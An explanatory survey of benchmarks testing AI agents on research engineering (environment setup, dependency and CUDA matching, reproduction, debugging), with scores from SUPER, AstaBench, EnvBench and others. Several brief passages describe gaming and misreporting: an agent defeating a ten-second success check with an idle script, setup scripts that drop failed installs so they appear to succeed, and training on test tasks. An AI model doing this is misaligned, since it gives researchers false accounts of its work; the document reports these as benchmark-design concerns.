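# Benchmarks of research engineering: how AI agents are tested on setup, debugging, reproduction and noisy experiments

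## What research engineering involves and which parts each benchmark tests

Research engineering is the work of turning code, or only a description of it, into a result that other people can check. In machine learning, it includes installing software, obtaining data, choosing settings, running programs that may take hours, fixing them when they fail, and repeating experiments to see whether a result holds. Since 2024, several research groups have turned parts of this work into benchmarks for AI agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them.

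An agent, in this field, is a language model that works in steps, issuing a command, reading the output and issuing another until it stops or runs out of time or money. A language model alone only produces text, so it needs software, called a scaffold, to act on a computer. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the scaffold gives the model the current context, picks out any request to use a tool, executes it, and appends the result before the next round. The scaffold also handles permissions and compresses the record of a long session. Claude Code and OpenHands are two scaffolds. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so a benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together.

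### One task from request to result

A researcher might ask an agent to train the text classifier from a paper's repository on a new dataset and report its F1 score on the validation set. The repository is the code and files that accompany the paper, usually on the code-sharing site GitHub. *SUPER* (2024), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, consists of similar requests.

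A metric is a number that measures how well a model does, and F1 is a common metric for classifiers. It combines precision P, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the true positives that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Calculating F1 from precision and recall is the easy part of the task. If a mailbox holds 80 spam messages and a filter flags 50 messages, 40 of them correctly, then precision is 40/50 = 0.8, recall is 40/80 = 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62.

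First the agent has to install the software the repository depends on. Python programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code published by other programmers, and different versions of a package may behave differently. Code from 2021 may need a 2021 version of some package, and the repository may not specify which one. Two packages may also require incompatible versions of a third, which is called a dependency conflict. Much machine-learning code runs on a GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel, and this requires more software. The operating system controls the GPU through a program called the driver, and packages such as PyTorch use the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computation on its GPUs. Everything from the packages to the hardware settings makes up the environment.

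Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ResearchEnvBench* that compatibility requirements run down this stack, from Python to the driver and the hardware, while failures usually appear at the top as error messages. A copy of PyTorch that does not match the CUDA version can therefore install without an error and fail only when the program first places data on the GPU. Even a careful author cannot rule out such failures. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list other reasons why published code fails on somebody else's machine, including a different operating system or processor architecture and old libraries that do not work with new hardware. *SUPER* reports a 2023 finding by Storks and colleagues that both novice and advanced researchers considered setting up the code base the hardest part of reproducing an experiment.

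The agent next has to load the data. If the repository already supports the new dataset, the agent may need to change only one line. If not, it may have to rename columns or write a new program to read the files. Sometimes a download is no longer available, or a script looks for files in folders that do not exist on the new machine. A misleading label is harder to notice. Rank and colleagues mention a dataset whose "train" portion contains the evaluation questions. A model that trains on those questions gets a high score that is a poor measure of how it would do on new ones.

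Then the agent has to configure the experiment. This includes setting the hyperparameters, which a person chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) or the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The configuration also covers the data, model, preprocessing, random seed and evaluation script. Papers and instructions leave some of these choices open, and two competent people who fill the gaps differently will get different F1 scores from the same code. *SUPER* therefore asked its hired experts to record every unspecified decision, down to the choice of a delimiter token, and added those decisions to the task.

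To run the experiment, the agent has to find the right command and fit the job to the machine. A program can run out of memory or disk space, or need more time than the agent has left. In *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), some agents started commands that overloaded the machine, so the system killed the process and the attempt ended early.

Debugging means finding and repairing the cause of a failure. Sometimes the program stops and prints a traceback, a list of the calls that led to the error, which gives the agent somewhere to start. Other failures produce no error message. If the script trains for three epochs when the request specified ten, or reads the old dataset instead of the new one, it finishes normally and prints a plausible number. A log that ends in "training completed" is evidence that the step ran, but not that it used the right settings or data.

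Suppose the classifier reaches an F1 of 0.71 and an older method reached 0.70. Researchers should repeat the experiment before calling this an improvement. Training programs use random numbers, for instance to set the model's initial weights and to shuffle the data. The number that starts the random sequence is called the random seed. The same seed should give the same sequence, though hardware and software can still introduce differences. Changing the seed changes the sequence and usually shifts the score slightly. If scores vary by 0.02 between seeds, a gain of 0.01 in a single run is weak evidence that the classifier is better.

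An agent can do everything else correctly and still copy the wrong score into its final report. A script may print F1 for both the training and the validation data after every epoch. With more than two classes, there are also several kinds of F1. Macro-F1 computes a score for each class and averages the scores with equal weight, while micro-F1 pools all the decisions before computing the score, so large classes count for more.

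### Reproduction and replication

Authors in this field do not always distinguish reproduction from replication. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) uses reproduction to mean confirming a finding by running the original code, and replication to mean confirming it by writing new code from the paper's description. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, covers the range between the two by removing functions from a working repository. The more functions it removes, the more the agent has to rebuild from the paper's text.

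*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a paper and forbids them to look at its original code. It counts a result as replicated only if the agent's own code produces it again on a fresh machine, so replication in this strict sense includes a reproduction.

Strictly speaking, the F1 request above is neither. It uses the authors' code on data they never tried, so there is no published number to compare against. Somebody has to do the task first and write a reference solution, which supplies the expected answer. The verifier, a program that the agent usually cannot see, then checks whether the agent's result agrees with that answer.

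### The contrast with coding tests

Older tests of programming ability are far narrower. In HumanEval, a well-known example, a model receives the opening of a Python function with a short description of what it should do, and writes the rest. Unit tests then call the function with known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. The prompt contains everything the model needs, and the tests take only moments to run. For the F1 request, however, the necessary information is scattered across a repository, a dataset and a machine, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

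*SWE-bench* (2023) is closer to real work than earlier benchmarks. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python repositories, each based on a GitHub issue (a bug report or a request) and the code change that resolved it. The model receives the whole codebase and the issue text, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. This often requires coordinated changes in several files, which makes the task much harder than completing one function.

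But the agent starts with the necessary software already installed, in versions that somebody else has worked out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the agent works in a sandbox with the necessary dependencies, and that each question has its own sandbox containing the repository as it was just before the original fix. These sandboxes are containers, which are closed-off workspaces with their own files and software that start in the same state every time. Docker is a common program for running containers, and an image is the stored template from which a container starts. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes three layers of images, with common software at the bottom, about 60 Python environments above it, and each task's specific dependencies on top.

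In SWE-bench, the agent changes code in an environment that is already set up, whereas in ResearchEnvBench it has to build an environment in which the existing code runs. It may add helper scripts in ResearchEnvBench, but it may not change the repository's tracked files. Success on SWE-bench is therefore poor evidence of success on ResearchEnvBench, even when the repositories look alike.

### When preinstalled software is the better choice

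Not every benchmark needs to start from an empty machine. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym* to test whether agents can come up with better methods, so they set up and activate each task's software environment in advance. They took five recent conference papers, kept each repository's data, evaluation scripts and baseline methods (the older methods used for comparison), and withheld the method the paper proposed. The agent has to devise its own method and try to beat the baselines.

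Their reason is that a missing library would otherwise confound the measurement, because an agent might fail before its ideas were tested. Suppose one agent sets up the environment in half of its attempts and finds a better method in a fifth of those, while another sets it up in a fifth of its attempts and finds a better method in half of those. Both succeed in one attempt out of ten, although their strengths are quite different. Garikaparthi and colleagues also put each withheld method back into its prepared repository and recovered the paper's scores with small deviations, which gives some assurance that the starting point works.

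Wang, Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that without a working environment, nobody can verify an agent's ability to propose experiments in practice. This is a fair objection to reading a ResearchGym score as a measure of independent research from start to finish. It is weaker against ResearchGym itself, which is meant to measure ideas and their implementation and states openly that it omits installation.

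A middle course is to keep the task fixed and vary the help. In CORE-Bench, the agent answers the same questions about a paper at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level it receives the finished output, at the next a Dockerfile (a recipe for building the container) with instructions for running it, and at the hardest only the code and data with a README (the authors' introductory notes). A drop in score from one level to the next gives some indication of how well the agent handles the added step.

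### Who does what in nine benchmarks

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests lower-level setup than ResearchEnvBench. Agents start on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and must set up even the GPU driver. DeployBench also forbids Docker, partly because some tasks involve building and booting a custom Linux kernel, which a container cannot host. RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) consists of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, with results from human experts for comparison.

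| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Steps left to the agent | What the benchmark checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPER (full tasks) | A repository, a request and some required settings | Install, load data, configure, run, debug, report | Reported values against an expert's solution; partial credit for signs of completed steps |
| ResearchEnvBench | A repository in a container with GPU drivers but no machine-learning frameworks | Install packages and CUDA tools, match versions, compile components | Imports, then execution on a CPU, one GPU and several GPUs; truth of the agent's own status report |
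| DeployBench | A paper, its repository and a fresh virtual machine without GPU drivers | Install everything, repair old code, decide when the environment is ready | Outputs and runtime evidence from a short version of an experiment in the paper |
| CORE-Bench (hardest level) | Code, data and a README | Install, find the right command, run, locate results | Answers to questions about the output, against the results of manual reruns |
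| AutoExperiment | A paper without its numerical results, a repository with missing functions, a working environment and the run command | Write the missing functions, run, debug, report | Whether results lie within 5% of those from the original code |
| PaperBench | A paper and clarifications, without the authors' code | Write all the code, run the experiments, supply a script that repeats them | Code, execution and results, which a language model grades against a detailed rubric after a fresh run |
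| MLE-bench | A competition from the Kaggle website, its data, useful packages and a format checker | Prepare data, build and train a model, debug, submit predictions | Accuracy or another metric on test data, against human competitors |
| RE-Bench | A hand-built research task | Open-ended research and engineering | Performance on the task, against human experts |
| PostTrainBench | A base language model, a target test, the main packages and an evaluation script | Find data, choose a method and hyperparameters, write the training code, run, debug | The trained model's score on the target test, after a check for cheating |

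The parts of research engineering that different benchmarks test are not always as separate as they look in a table. In PostTrainBench, for example, the agent may install more packages for its experiments, but the final model has to run with the packages installed at the start. An agent that ignores this rule can train a good model and still submit something that fails to load.

More importantly, little of the table concerns repeating experiments. *SUPER* kept only solutions that gave the same values on repeated runs, within a small tolerance, and Siegel and colleagues selected papers whose results vary little. Both choices make sense because a verifier needs a stable answer to compare with. But they also let an agent pass such a task without asking whether a second run would agree with the first, a question that a researcher with a one-point gain in F1 cannot avoid.

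## Turning a little-used research repository into a test

Before 2024, benchmarks that had agents run machine-learning code mostly used code that many people had already run. ML-Bench, for example, used 18 repositories with a median of 9,632 GitHub stars, and it did not check whether the resulting metrics were correct. (Any GitHub user can star a project to bookmark it, so stars are a rough guide to popularity.) The Allen Institute for AI presented *SUPER* as the first benchmark of setting up and running tasks from research repositories. The claim rests on two differences. *SUPER* uses obscure repositories, with a median of 14 stars, and it compares the numbers an agent reports with the correct ones.

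Obscurity matters because popular code gets repaired. If the installation instructions for a package with ten thousand stars stop working, users report the problem and someone fixes it. Nobody may well have tried the code in a repository with 14 stars since the paper appeared, so a researcher who wants to build on it has to find out alone which parts still work.

The researchers started from Papers With Code, a database that links papers to their repositories. They kept papers about text with repositories from 2021 or later, reviewed a sample and wrote 45 tasks by hand, each on a different repository. A few of the repositories are well known, such as the one for ColBERT, a text-search model from Stanford, which had 2,826 stars in September 2024. Each task starts from one experiment that the README mentions or that a script in the repository runs. Where possible, the researchers then changed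 the dataset or the model so that copying a command from the README would not be enough.

### What the hired experts delivered

The researchers hired freelance programmers through Upwork to write the reference solutions, after testing applicants on a pilot task that the researchers had already solved. The programmers earned $30 to $40 an hour and had four hours per task, with up to two more on request. The researchers told them to skip a task if installation alone took over an hour. Fifty solutions cost $6,580 in total, or about $130 each, and 45 of them went into the benchmark.

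Each expert worked in a Jupyter notebook, which divides code into short blocks called cells that can be run one at a time. Later cells can use the results of earlier ones. The average solution has 14.4 cells and 44.3 lines of code. These counts understate the work, since experts could browse files in an editor and did not always keep their failed attempts, while an agent has to issue a command for every file it reads.

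Along with the notebook, each expert submitted the answers, the commit (which identifies the exact version of the repository) and a list of every installed package with its version number. Experts used default settings where these existed and listed any other choices, such as a batch size of 8. The researchers then added those choices to the task.

The researchers then checked that each notebook followed the task and ran in the benchmark's own environment, that the list of choices was complete, and that repeated runs agreed to within 0.01. They threw out solutions that needed a different version of Python, which their notebook environment could not handle. This exclusion and the one-hour rule on installation kept out some of the environments that were hardest to set up.

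The recorded versions make the reference solution repeatable, but an agent still downloads code from GitHub, packages through pip (Python's package installer) and datasets from wherever their owners host them. The researchers accepted this to keep the test realistic. The same task may therefore get harder over the years as links break and packages change, so scores from 2024 and 2026 are not strictly comparable.

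### Ten minutes without a GPU

Every task takes at most ten minutes to run on an ordinary processor (a CPU), including installation and training. To stay within this limit, tasks use small models, such as the smallest GPT-2, and their instructions restrict the work, for example to the first ten examples of a dataset or a single epoch of training. Agents got 30 minutes of execution time per task, not counting the time the language model took to reply. Computing cost two or three cents per problem, far less than the fees for the language model.

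*SUPER* argues that these restrictions do not make the tasks easier and often make them harder. This is convincing for code editing. An agent that may load only ten examples has to find where the script reads its data, and code written for a GPU may move data to it in a dozen files. But the restrictions also spare the agent from matching a driver to CUDA, fitting a large model into GPU memory or deciding whether a six-hour run is going well. The resulting scores are also scientifically meaningless, since a classifier trained on ten examples is close to guessing. A researcher who sees an F1 of 0.12 on a full dataset will suspect a mistake, but on ten examples it might well be the right answer. The agent therefore loses one of the ordinary ways of catching its own errors.

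### Making 152 smaller problems by masking

The score on a failed end-to-end task gives little information about what went wrong, because an agent that completes nine steps and fails at the tenth gets the same zero as one that never installs the first package. The researchers therefore cut smaller problems out of the 45 expert notebooks, using a method they call masking. Masking is loosely based on cloze tests, language exercises in which students fill in words missing from a text.

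Suppose a notebook installs packages, loads a dataset, changes the code to run on a CPU and then trains a model. The researchers group the cells by purpose and remove one group, such as the CPU changes. Next they pick a goal with a clear sign of success, such as running the training script until it prints its metrics. They then run all the cells that don't depend on the missing ones. The agent receives these cells and their outputs, as if they were its own earlier steps, plus a short description of the remaining work. It has to write the missing code and reach the goal.

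This produced 152 sub-problems. They resemble the everyday use of a coding assistant, where a person has done some of the work and can describe what remains. They are also easier than real work because everything before the gap is correct, so an agent never has to deal with a bad decision it made many steps earlier. AutoExperiment, a later benchmark, also masks code, but it removes functions from the repository itself.

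### Generated tasks for training

Forty-five tasks are enough to test an agent but too few to train one, so the researchers had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, write more for development. They first used GPT-4o to check whether each of 5,915 repositories could run on a CPU, supported a common dataset and a small model, and had an example command in its README, which left 1,006. GPT-4o then wrote a task for each, and 604 remained after further filtering.

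No expert solved these tasks, and some have no solution. In a sample of 100, the researchers judged 81 feasible. Most of the other 19 had dead or restricted links, missing code, or a confused request, such as using a classification-only model to generate text. Even an agent that made no mistakes would probably score well below 100%.

### Three ways to score an attempt

For the expert tasks and the sub-problems, the main measure is accuracy. A task may ask for several values, and accuracy is the share of them that match the reference answer to within 0.01:

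accuracy = correct values / requested values

An agent that has to report precision, recall and F1 and gets two of them right scores 2/3. The 16.3% figure is an average of these scores, although people commonly say, as *SUPER* itself does, that the agent "solved" 16.3% of the tasks.

The second measure gives credit for progress. The researchers took two to six landmarks from each expert notebook. These are pieces of output that indicate a finished step, such as a data-loading progress bar at 100%. The landmark score is the share of them that appear anywhere in the agent's output. An agent can have a perfect landmark score and an accuracy of zero, because a script can finish training with the wrong settings. Conversely, Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, had an average accuracy of 1.1% in one scaffold without reaching any landmarks, so it must have found some values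 by an unusual route or guessed them.

The generated tasks have no reference solution and therefore no landmarks, so the researchers only check that the requested script ran for at least ten seconds without raising an exception, Python's signal that something has failed. The ten-second minimum excludes scripts that stop immediately with a message about a missing argument.

The researchers tested this crude check on attempts at the 152 sub-problems, for which they also had the other scores. It agreed with the landmark score in 90% of cases, counting an attempt as successful if it reached more than half of the landmarks, but it agreed with accuracy in only 69%.

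The disagreements with the landmarks came from scripts that crashed late. Some produced the right answer and then failed on something unimportant, such as drawing a figure, so the check counted them as failures. Others ran past the ten-second mark but crashed before producing a result. A script can also run perfectly and still give an inaccurate answer because it used the wrong data. The agent in this comparison reached 72.5% of landmarks but had an accuracy of 41.6%. The 31-point gap happens to equal the rate of disagreement, which fits the idea that most of the disagreements were runs that finished with a wrong answer, though averages alone cannot prove it.

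An agent that knew about the check could also defeat it, as *SUPER* notes, for example by running a script that does nothing for eleven seconds. Later benchmarks hide their verifiers partly for this reason. Agreement of 69% is tolerable for ranking agents during development but too low for telling a researcher that a result is correct.

### The results of 2024

The researchers tried three scaffolds. The simplest, ReAct, has the model write down a thought before each action. ReAct-SUPER adds a command for editing files. SWE-agent, built to fix GitHub issues, also has tools for reading and scrolling through files. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 45 full tasks was 12.2% with ReAct, 14.4% with ReAct-SUPER and 16.3% with SWE-agent. Each figure is an average of three runs with a spread of one or two points, so SWE-agent's lead over ReAct-SUPER could easily be chance. No other model scored above 6.1%.

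On the sub-problems, SWE-agent with GPT-4o scored 46.1% for accuracy and reached 74.9% of the landmarks. The editing command alone raised ReAct's accuracy from 37.0% to 41.6%, because without it the agent edited files with sed, a command-line program designed for simple changes to single lines. Accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 41.6% to 45.4%, when the researchers had the model reflect on attempts that ended without an answer and try again, up to three times within the same overall budget.

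These figures are now old, but the breakdown by type of problem is still interesting. The table shows the number of sub-problems of each type, calculated from the published percentages, and leaves out four that fit no category.

| What the agent has to do | Sub-problems | Average lines of code in the expert's solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make GPU code run on a CPU | 11 | 5.1 | 73% |
| Fix an issue, such as mismatched array shapes | 14 | 5.8 | 61% |
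| Install packages and resolve version conflicts | 30 | 4.1 | 54% |
| Reach the goal, such as evaluating a model and reporting its metrics | 38 | 6.5 | 43% |
| Configure the experiment | 19 | 8.2 | 38% |
| Load a new dataset or change how data is loaded | 36 | 22.7 | 27% |

*SUPER* attributes the pattern to error messages. In the first three rows the agent usually has a specific message to work from, while in the last three it has to find out for itself how the repository works. The session records support this explanation. Agents often skipped the relevant files and guessed. They called scripts with arguments that did not exist, such as "n_examples=10", or overlooked an existing argument and tried unsuccessfully to get the same effect by rewriting files. Once they chose an approach, they stuck with it until it failed.

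Program length, shown in the third column, is another possible explanation, but only for part of the difference in accuracy. Experts needed 22.7 lines on average to load data, at least four times as many as in the CPU row, and longer programs offer more room for mistakes. However, reaching the goal took barely more code than fixing an issue, and accuracy was still 18 points lower.

Some of the percentages also come from few sub-problems. The 73% for CPU problems is about 8 out of 11, so one more failure would have lowered it by nine points. Pooling the rows makes the comparison less sensitive to single results. Agents scored about 60% on the 55 sub-problems in the first three rows and about 36% on the 93 in the last three, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The error message probably helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

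### Why full tasks score so much lower

The drop from 46.1% to 16.3% looks like a simple effect of multiplication. With 152 sub-problems for 45 tasks, there are about 3.4 per task. If a task were a chain of 3.4 steps, and each had a 46.1% chance of success whatever happened in the others, the chance of completing the chain would be

0.461^(152/45) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. The observed 16.3% is more than twice as high.

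The most natural explanation is that successes cluster. Some repositories are well organised and cause little trouble at any stage, while others cause trouble throughout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds at 72% of the steps in half of the repositories and at 20% in the other half. The average is still 46%, but the agent completes about 33% of the tasks in the first half and almost none in the second, or about 17% overall. Differences this large would explain the whole gap, whereas rates of 55% and 37% would give only about 8%. The average success rate per step therefore predicts complete successes poorly unless one also knows how the failures are distributed.

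The calculation is only rough, however. Each sub-problem asks the agent to fill a gap and then reach a goal, which can take more than one step, so the success rate on a single step may be higher than 46.1%. Some notebooks may also have yielded many sub-problems and others only one or two, and the short tasks would raise the expected average. Accuracy also gives partial credit, so 16.3% is not exactly the share of tasks completed.

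Other differences have the opposite effect and should push the full-task score below the product of the sub-problem scores. In a sub-problem, the description tells the agent which difficulty it faces, and everything before that point is correct. The agent could also process up to 400,000 tokens (word fragments) per sub-problem, but only 600,000 for an entire task. The observed score is still above 7%, which somewhat strengthens the case for clustering but doesn't show how much of the difference clustering explains.

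*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eleven benchmarks for scientific research agents, makes a similar calculation for much longer tasks that run from a research question to a written report. If each of ten steps succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, an agent should complete all ten about 3% of the time. The best agent completed 5% of the tasks, which is again slightly more than independence predicts and far below the success rate per step.

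### SUPER-Expert in AstaBench

AstaBench also includes the 45 expert tasks, under the name SUPER-Expert. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) describes them as the hardest part of the original benchmark because the agent starts from scratch, without hints or intermediate landmarks. The scores below are from 2025 and include 95% confidence intervals and the average language model cost per task. Asta Code is Ai2's scaffold for coding tasks, while Smolagents Coder is a general-purpose scaffold.

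| Model | Scaffold | Score on SUPER-Expert | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ReAct | 41.1% ± 12.9 | $0.59 |
| GPT-5 mini | ReAct | 34.6% ± 13.2 | $0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ReAct | 22.6% ± 11.1 | $0.45 |
| o3 | ReAct | 16.3% ± 9.6 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5 | Asta Code | 13.5% ± 9.4 | $0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Smolagents Coder | 11.7% ± 8.0 | $3.56 |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 5.9% ± 6.7 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5 | Smolagents Coder | 3.6% ± 4.8 | $0.08 |

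GPT-4o scores 5.9% in AstaBench, against 12.2% with ReAct in the original experiments. The tools and prompts differ, and with only 45 tasks the margin of error is wide enough to include the older figure, so comparing models within AstaBench is safer than comparing them across the two papers. GPT-5 scores seven times as high as GPT-4o in AstaBench, a difference far outside the margin of error, but its lead over its much cheaper mini version is within that margin.

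The chain calculation, with all the reservations above, helps to show how such a jump can happen. Over 3.4 independent steps, a score of 5.9% corresponds to a success rate of about 43% per step, and 41.1% to about 77%. The agent therefore completes about seven times as many tasks with less than double the success rate per step.

The scaffold's large effect is more surprising. GPT-5 falls from 41.1% to 3.6% when Smolagents Coder replaces ReAct, a larger difference than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Testing GPT-5 only in Smolagents Coder would therefore have suggested that the newest model of the time could hardly run a research repository. Bragg and colleagues speculate that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for workflows like ReAct, at the expense of others. GPT-5 cost only eight cents per task in Smolagents Coder, against 59 in ReAct, so it probably gave up early or did much less checking.

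Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports the latest round of results, dated April 30, 2026, for six newer models run in ReAct, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 had the best overall score across the eleven benchmarks, 58.0% at $3.54 per problem, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61. GPT-5.5 led the Code & Execution category, which consists of SUPER-Expert, DS-1000 (a set of short data-science exercises), and a version of CORE-Bench's hardest level without the tasks that need a GPU. The top scores in this category had risen substantially since the first round in August 2025.

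An agent that leads the category may not lead on SUPER-Expert. In 2025, o3 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5 on the CORE-Bench tasks but 25 points lower on SUPER-Expert, even though both tests involve running other people's research code. Still, given the rise, the 2025 figure of 41.1% probably underestimates what current agents can do.

Future scores will also need a check on whether the model trained on the test tasks. Ai2 reports that General Reasoning, a company that builds training environments for AI models, has put SUPER-Expert on its platform OpenReward. AstaBench has 50 validation problems for SUPER-Expert alongside the 45 test tasks, and training on the validation problems would be fine. But a model that had practised on the test tasks could get the right F1 score for a repository it had set up hundreds of times and still be unable to set up an unfamiliar one.

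## Installing dependencies and matching them to the hardware

The installation problems in SUPER did not involve a GPU, but most deep-learning code is written for one. An agent therefore usually has to match compiled software and drivers as well as Python packages.

### Two packages that need different versions of a third

Suppose a repository uses packages A and B, which both depend on numpy, Python's standard library for numerical arrays. A needs numpy 1.21 or later, but below 2.0. The latest version of B, 3.1, needs numpy 2.0 or later, while B 3.0 accepts 1.23 or later. A Python environment can normally hold only one version of numpy, so the agent has to find one that lies in both ranges:

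A with B 3.1: 1.21 ≤ numpy < 2.0 and numpy ≥ 2.0, so no version works

A with B 3.0: 1.21 ≤ numpy < 2.0 and numpy ≥ 1.23, so any version from 1.23 up to, but not including, 2.0 works

The agent can therefore install A, B 3.0 and, for example, numpy 1.26. If it installs the latest version of everything, it gets B 3.1 and numpy 2, and A stops working.

It also matters whether the agent installs the packages together or separately. If the agent names A and B in one command without version numbers, pip can try older versions of B until it reaches 3.0. If the agent installs A first and B later, pip chooses B 3.1 and replaces numpy 1.26 with a 2.x version. It reports the conflict with A but leaves the new packages in place, and the command still succeeds.

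Authors can avoid this by pinning versions, which means listing exact version numbers in the requirements, or by publishing a lock file, a complete record of versions chosen to work together. But pins can also conflict. If the list specifies B 3.1 and that version conflicts with another package, pip cannot fall back on an older one and stops with an error.

*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind in fhempy, a smart-home project. The project's lock file contained a conflict, so the installation command failed. A setup agent called Repo2Run repeated similar commands and then switched to pip, which installed different versions from those in the lock file and caused further errors.

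The declared ranges can also be wrong. A package A written in 2022 may list numpy 1.21 or later as a requirement, although nobody could have tested it with numpy 2.0, which came out in 2024. In that case pip installs numpy 2 without an error, and A fails when somebody runs it.

### Why consistent Python versions are not enough

Many Python packages contain compiled extensions, which are parts written in a language such as C++ or Fortran and translated into machine code for speed. To work together, compiled parts must be binary compatible, which means they match on details that don't appear in the Python code, such as memory layout and internal function names. The same source code may work with two versions of a library but need compiling separately for each. Numpy 2.0, for example, changed its binary interface, so extensions compiled for numpy 1.x can fail under 2.x until somebody recompiles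 them.

pip usually downloads a ready-compiled package, called a wheel. If no wheel fits the machine, it tries to compile the source code, which requires a compiler and often other system software. A wheel can also fail on an unsuitable system. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026), in *EnvAgent*, give the example of a wheel that needs a newer glibc (the basic C library that most Linux programs use) than the container provides. They also mention pairs of libraries that need incompatible versions of the same compiled component, with a workaround that neither library documents.

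*FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark of making code faster, has to compile packages from source because a wheel contains the released version, not the code change under test. An automated pipeline found working build scripts for 1,232 of 3,181 code changes (39%), at a cost of $446, before the researchers stopped for lack of resources. More attempts might have raised that rate, but it still suggests that compilation often needs more than a standard command.

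Code that runs on a GPU has more versions to match. The driver supports CUDA up to a certain version. Each PyTorch wheel is built for one CUDA version, and generally works with newer drivers but not with much older ones. Extensions with their own GPU code, such as FlashAttention (a fast implementation of the attention operation in language models), have to match both PyTorch and CUDA. If an agent upgrades PyTorch because another package needs a newer version, a working copy of FlashAttention may no longer load. pip may report no conflict, since the new version still fits the declared version ranges.

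### What earlier benchmarks checked

Most earlier benchmarks of environment setup could not detect such a failure, because they used simpler checks or software that needs no GPU. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) checks Python code for imports of packages that are not installed. *Beyond pip install* (Milliken, Kang and Yoo, 2024) introduced an agent called Installamatic and a benchmark that requires at least one of the project's own tests to pass. *Repo2Run* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a method. According to *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026), it builds a Docker image, runs the tests, analyses failures and writes a final Dockerfile from the commands that worked. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gives each task its own command to check whether the setup works.

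| Benchmark | Tasks | Sign of success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench | 329 Python and 665 Java or Kotlin repositories | No missing imports (Python) or successful compilation (Java and Kotlin) | Any failure that appears only when the program runs |
| Installamatic | 40 Python repositories | At least one test passes | Failures in everything that test does not use |
| Repo2Run | Python repositories | The image builds and the tests run | Documented commands that no test covers, and hardware mismatches |
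| SetupBench | 93 tasks, including databases and background services | A fixed command succeeds | Anything that command does not use, and the GPU software of deep learning |

Wang and colleagues list Installamatic's check as build success in their comparison of benchmarks. The check requires a passing test, which is stronger evidence than a successful build because at least some of the project's code has to run. Installamatic set up 21 of the 40 repositories by this standard. All 40 had at least 1,000 GitHub stars, so they were probably better documented than most research code.

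EnvBench is much larger because its check takes little compute. Eliseeva and colleagues at the software company JetBrains excluded the 62 Python repositories that a simple script could set up correctly by installing what the usual requirements files list. For each remaining repository, the agent has to write a shell script, which the benchmark runs in a fresh container. The program pyright then checks the Python code for imports that it cannot match to an installed package. Even one missing import counts as a failure.

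The best agent, a simple one with GPT-4o and a command line, passed on only 22 of the 329 Python repositories (6.7%), although 310 of its scripts (94%) finished without an error. Most scripts ran without errors because they contained only commands that had already succeeded when the agent tried them, and left out any installation that had failed.

The 6.7% should also be compared with a ceiling well below 100%. Two of the JetBrains researchers wrote setup scripts for 30 randomly chosen repositories, and only 20 passed. The failures had causes such as Python 2 modules in newer code and imports resolved at runtime, which pyright cannot follow. One project still had 248 unresolved imports after expert setup. The check can be too strict, because a project may run well without every import in its repository. But the agents did far worse than the experts, passing at most three of the same 30.

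The check can also be too lenient. Zhou and colleagues ran EnvBench's setup agent with a newer model, Qwen3.5-Plus, on 100 of the benchmark's repositories. They then had one agent investigate each finished environment for faults and another verify each reported fault by running its own commands. Pyright passed 90% of the environments, but only 38% passed when the investigating agent checked whether the dependencies could be imported. (The 90% is not comparable with the earlier 6.7%, because the model and the selection of repositories differ.) Across three specialised setup tools, the tools' own signs of success, such as a finished Docker build, overstated the pass rate by 23 to 52 percentage points.

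SetupBench tests something closer to what people usually mean by "it works". In 2025, agents in the OpenHands scaffold succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of its repository tasks, and Arora and colleagues found that some changes to the environment did not persist. For example, an agent might set a variable in its own command-line session and run the program successfully, but the setting disappears when the session closes. A check in a new session reveals this problem, but the agent's log does not, because it records only the successful run.

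### ResearchEnvBench

Wang and colleagues designed ResearchEnvBench, published in March 2026, around failures that appear only when code runs on a GPU. They searched GitHub for Python repositories created since the start of 2024, with at least 100 stars, a README that mentions research terms such as "arXiv", and signs of GPU use. They also looked for training on several GPUs and CUDA source files that need compiling. After automatic filtering and a manual check that the code could run, 44 repositories remained, including image generators, speech models and software for running language models.

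The agent starts in a container with two Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs and a driver that supports CUDA 12.4, but without PyTorch or the CUDA compiler. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the benchmark ends its access and runs six hidden checks:

- C0 counts missing imports with pyright, as EnvBench does.
- C1 runs the repository's own training or inference program on the CPU, in the smallest possible configuration. (Inference means using a trained model.)
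- C2 checks whether the deep-learning framework, such as PyTorch, can access the GPU.
- C3 runs an actual computation on one GPU.
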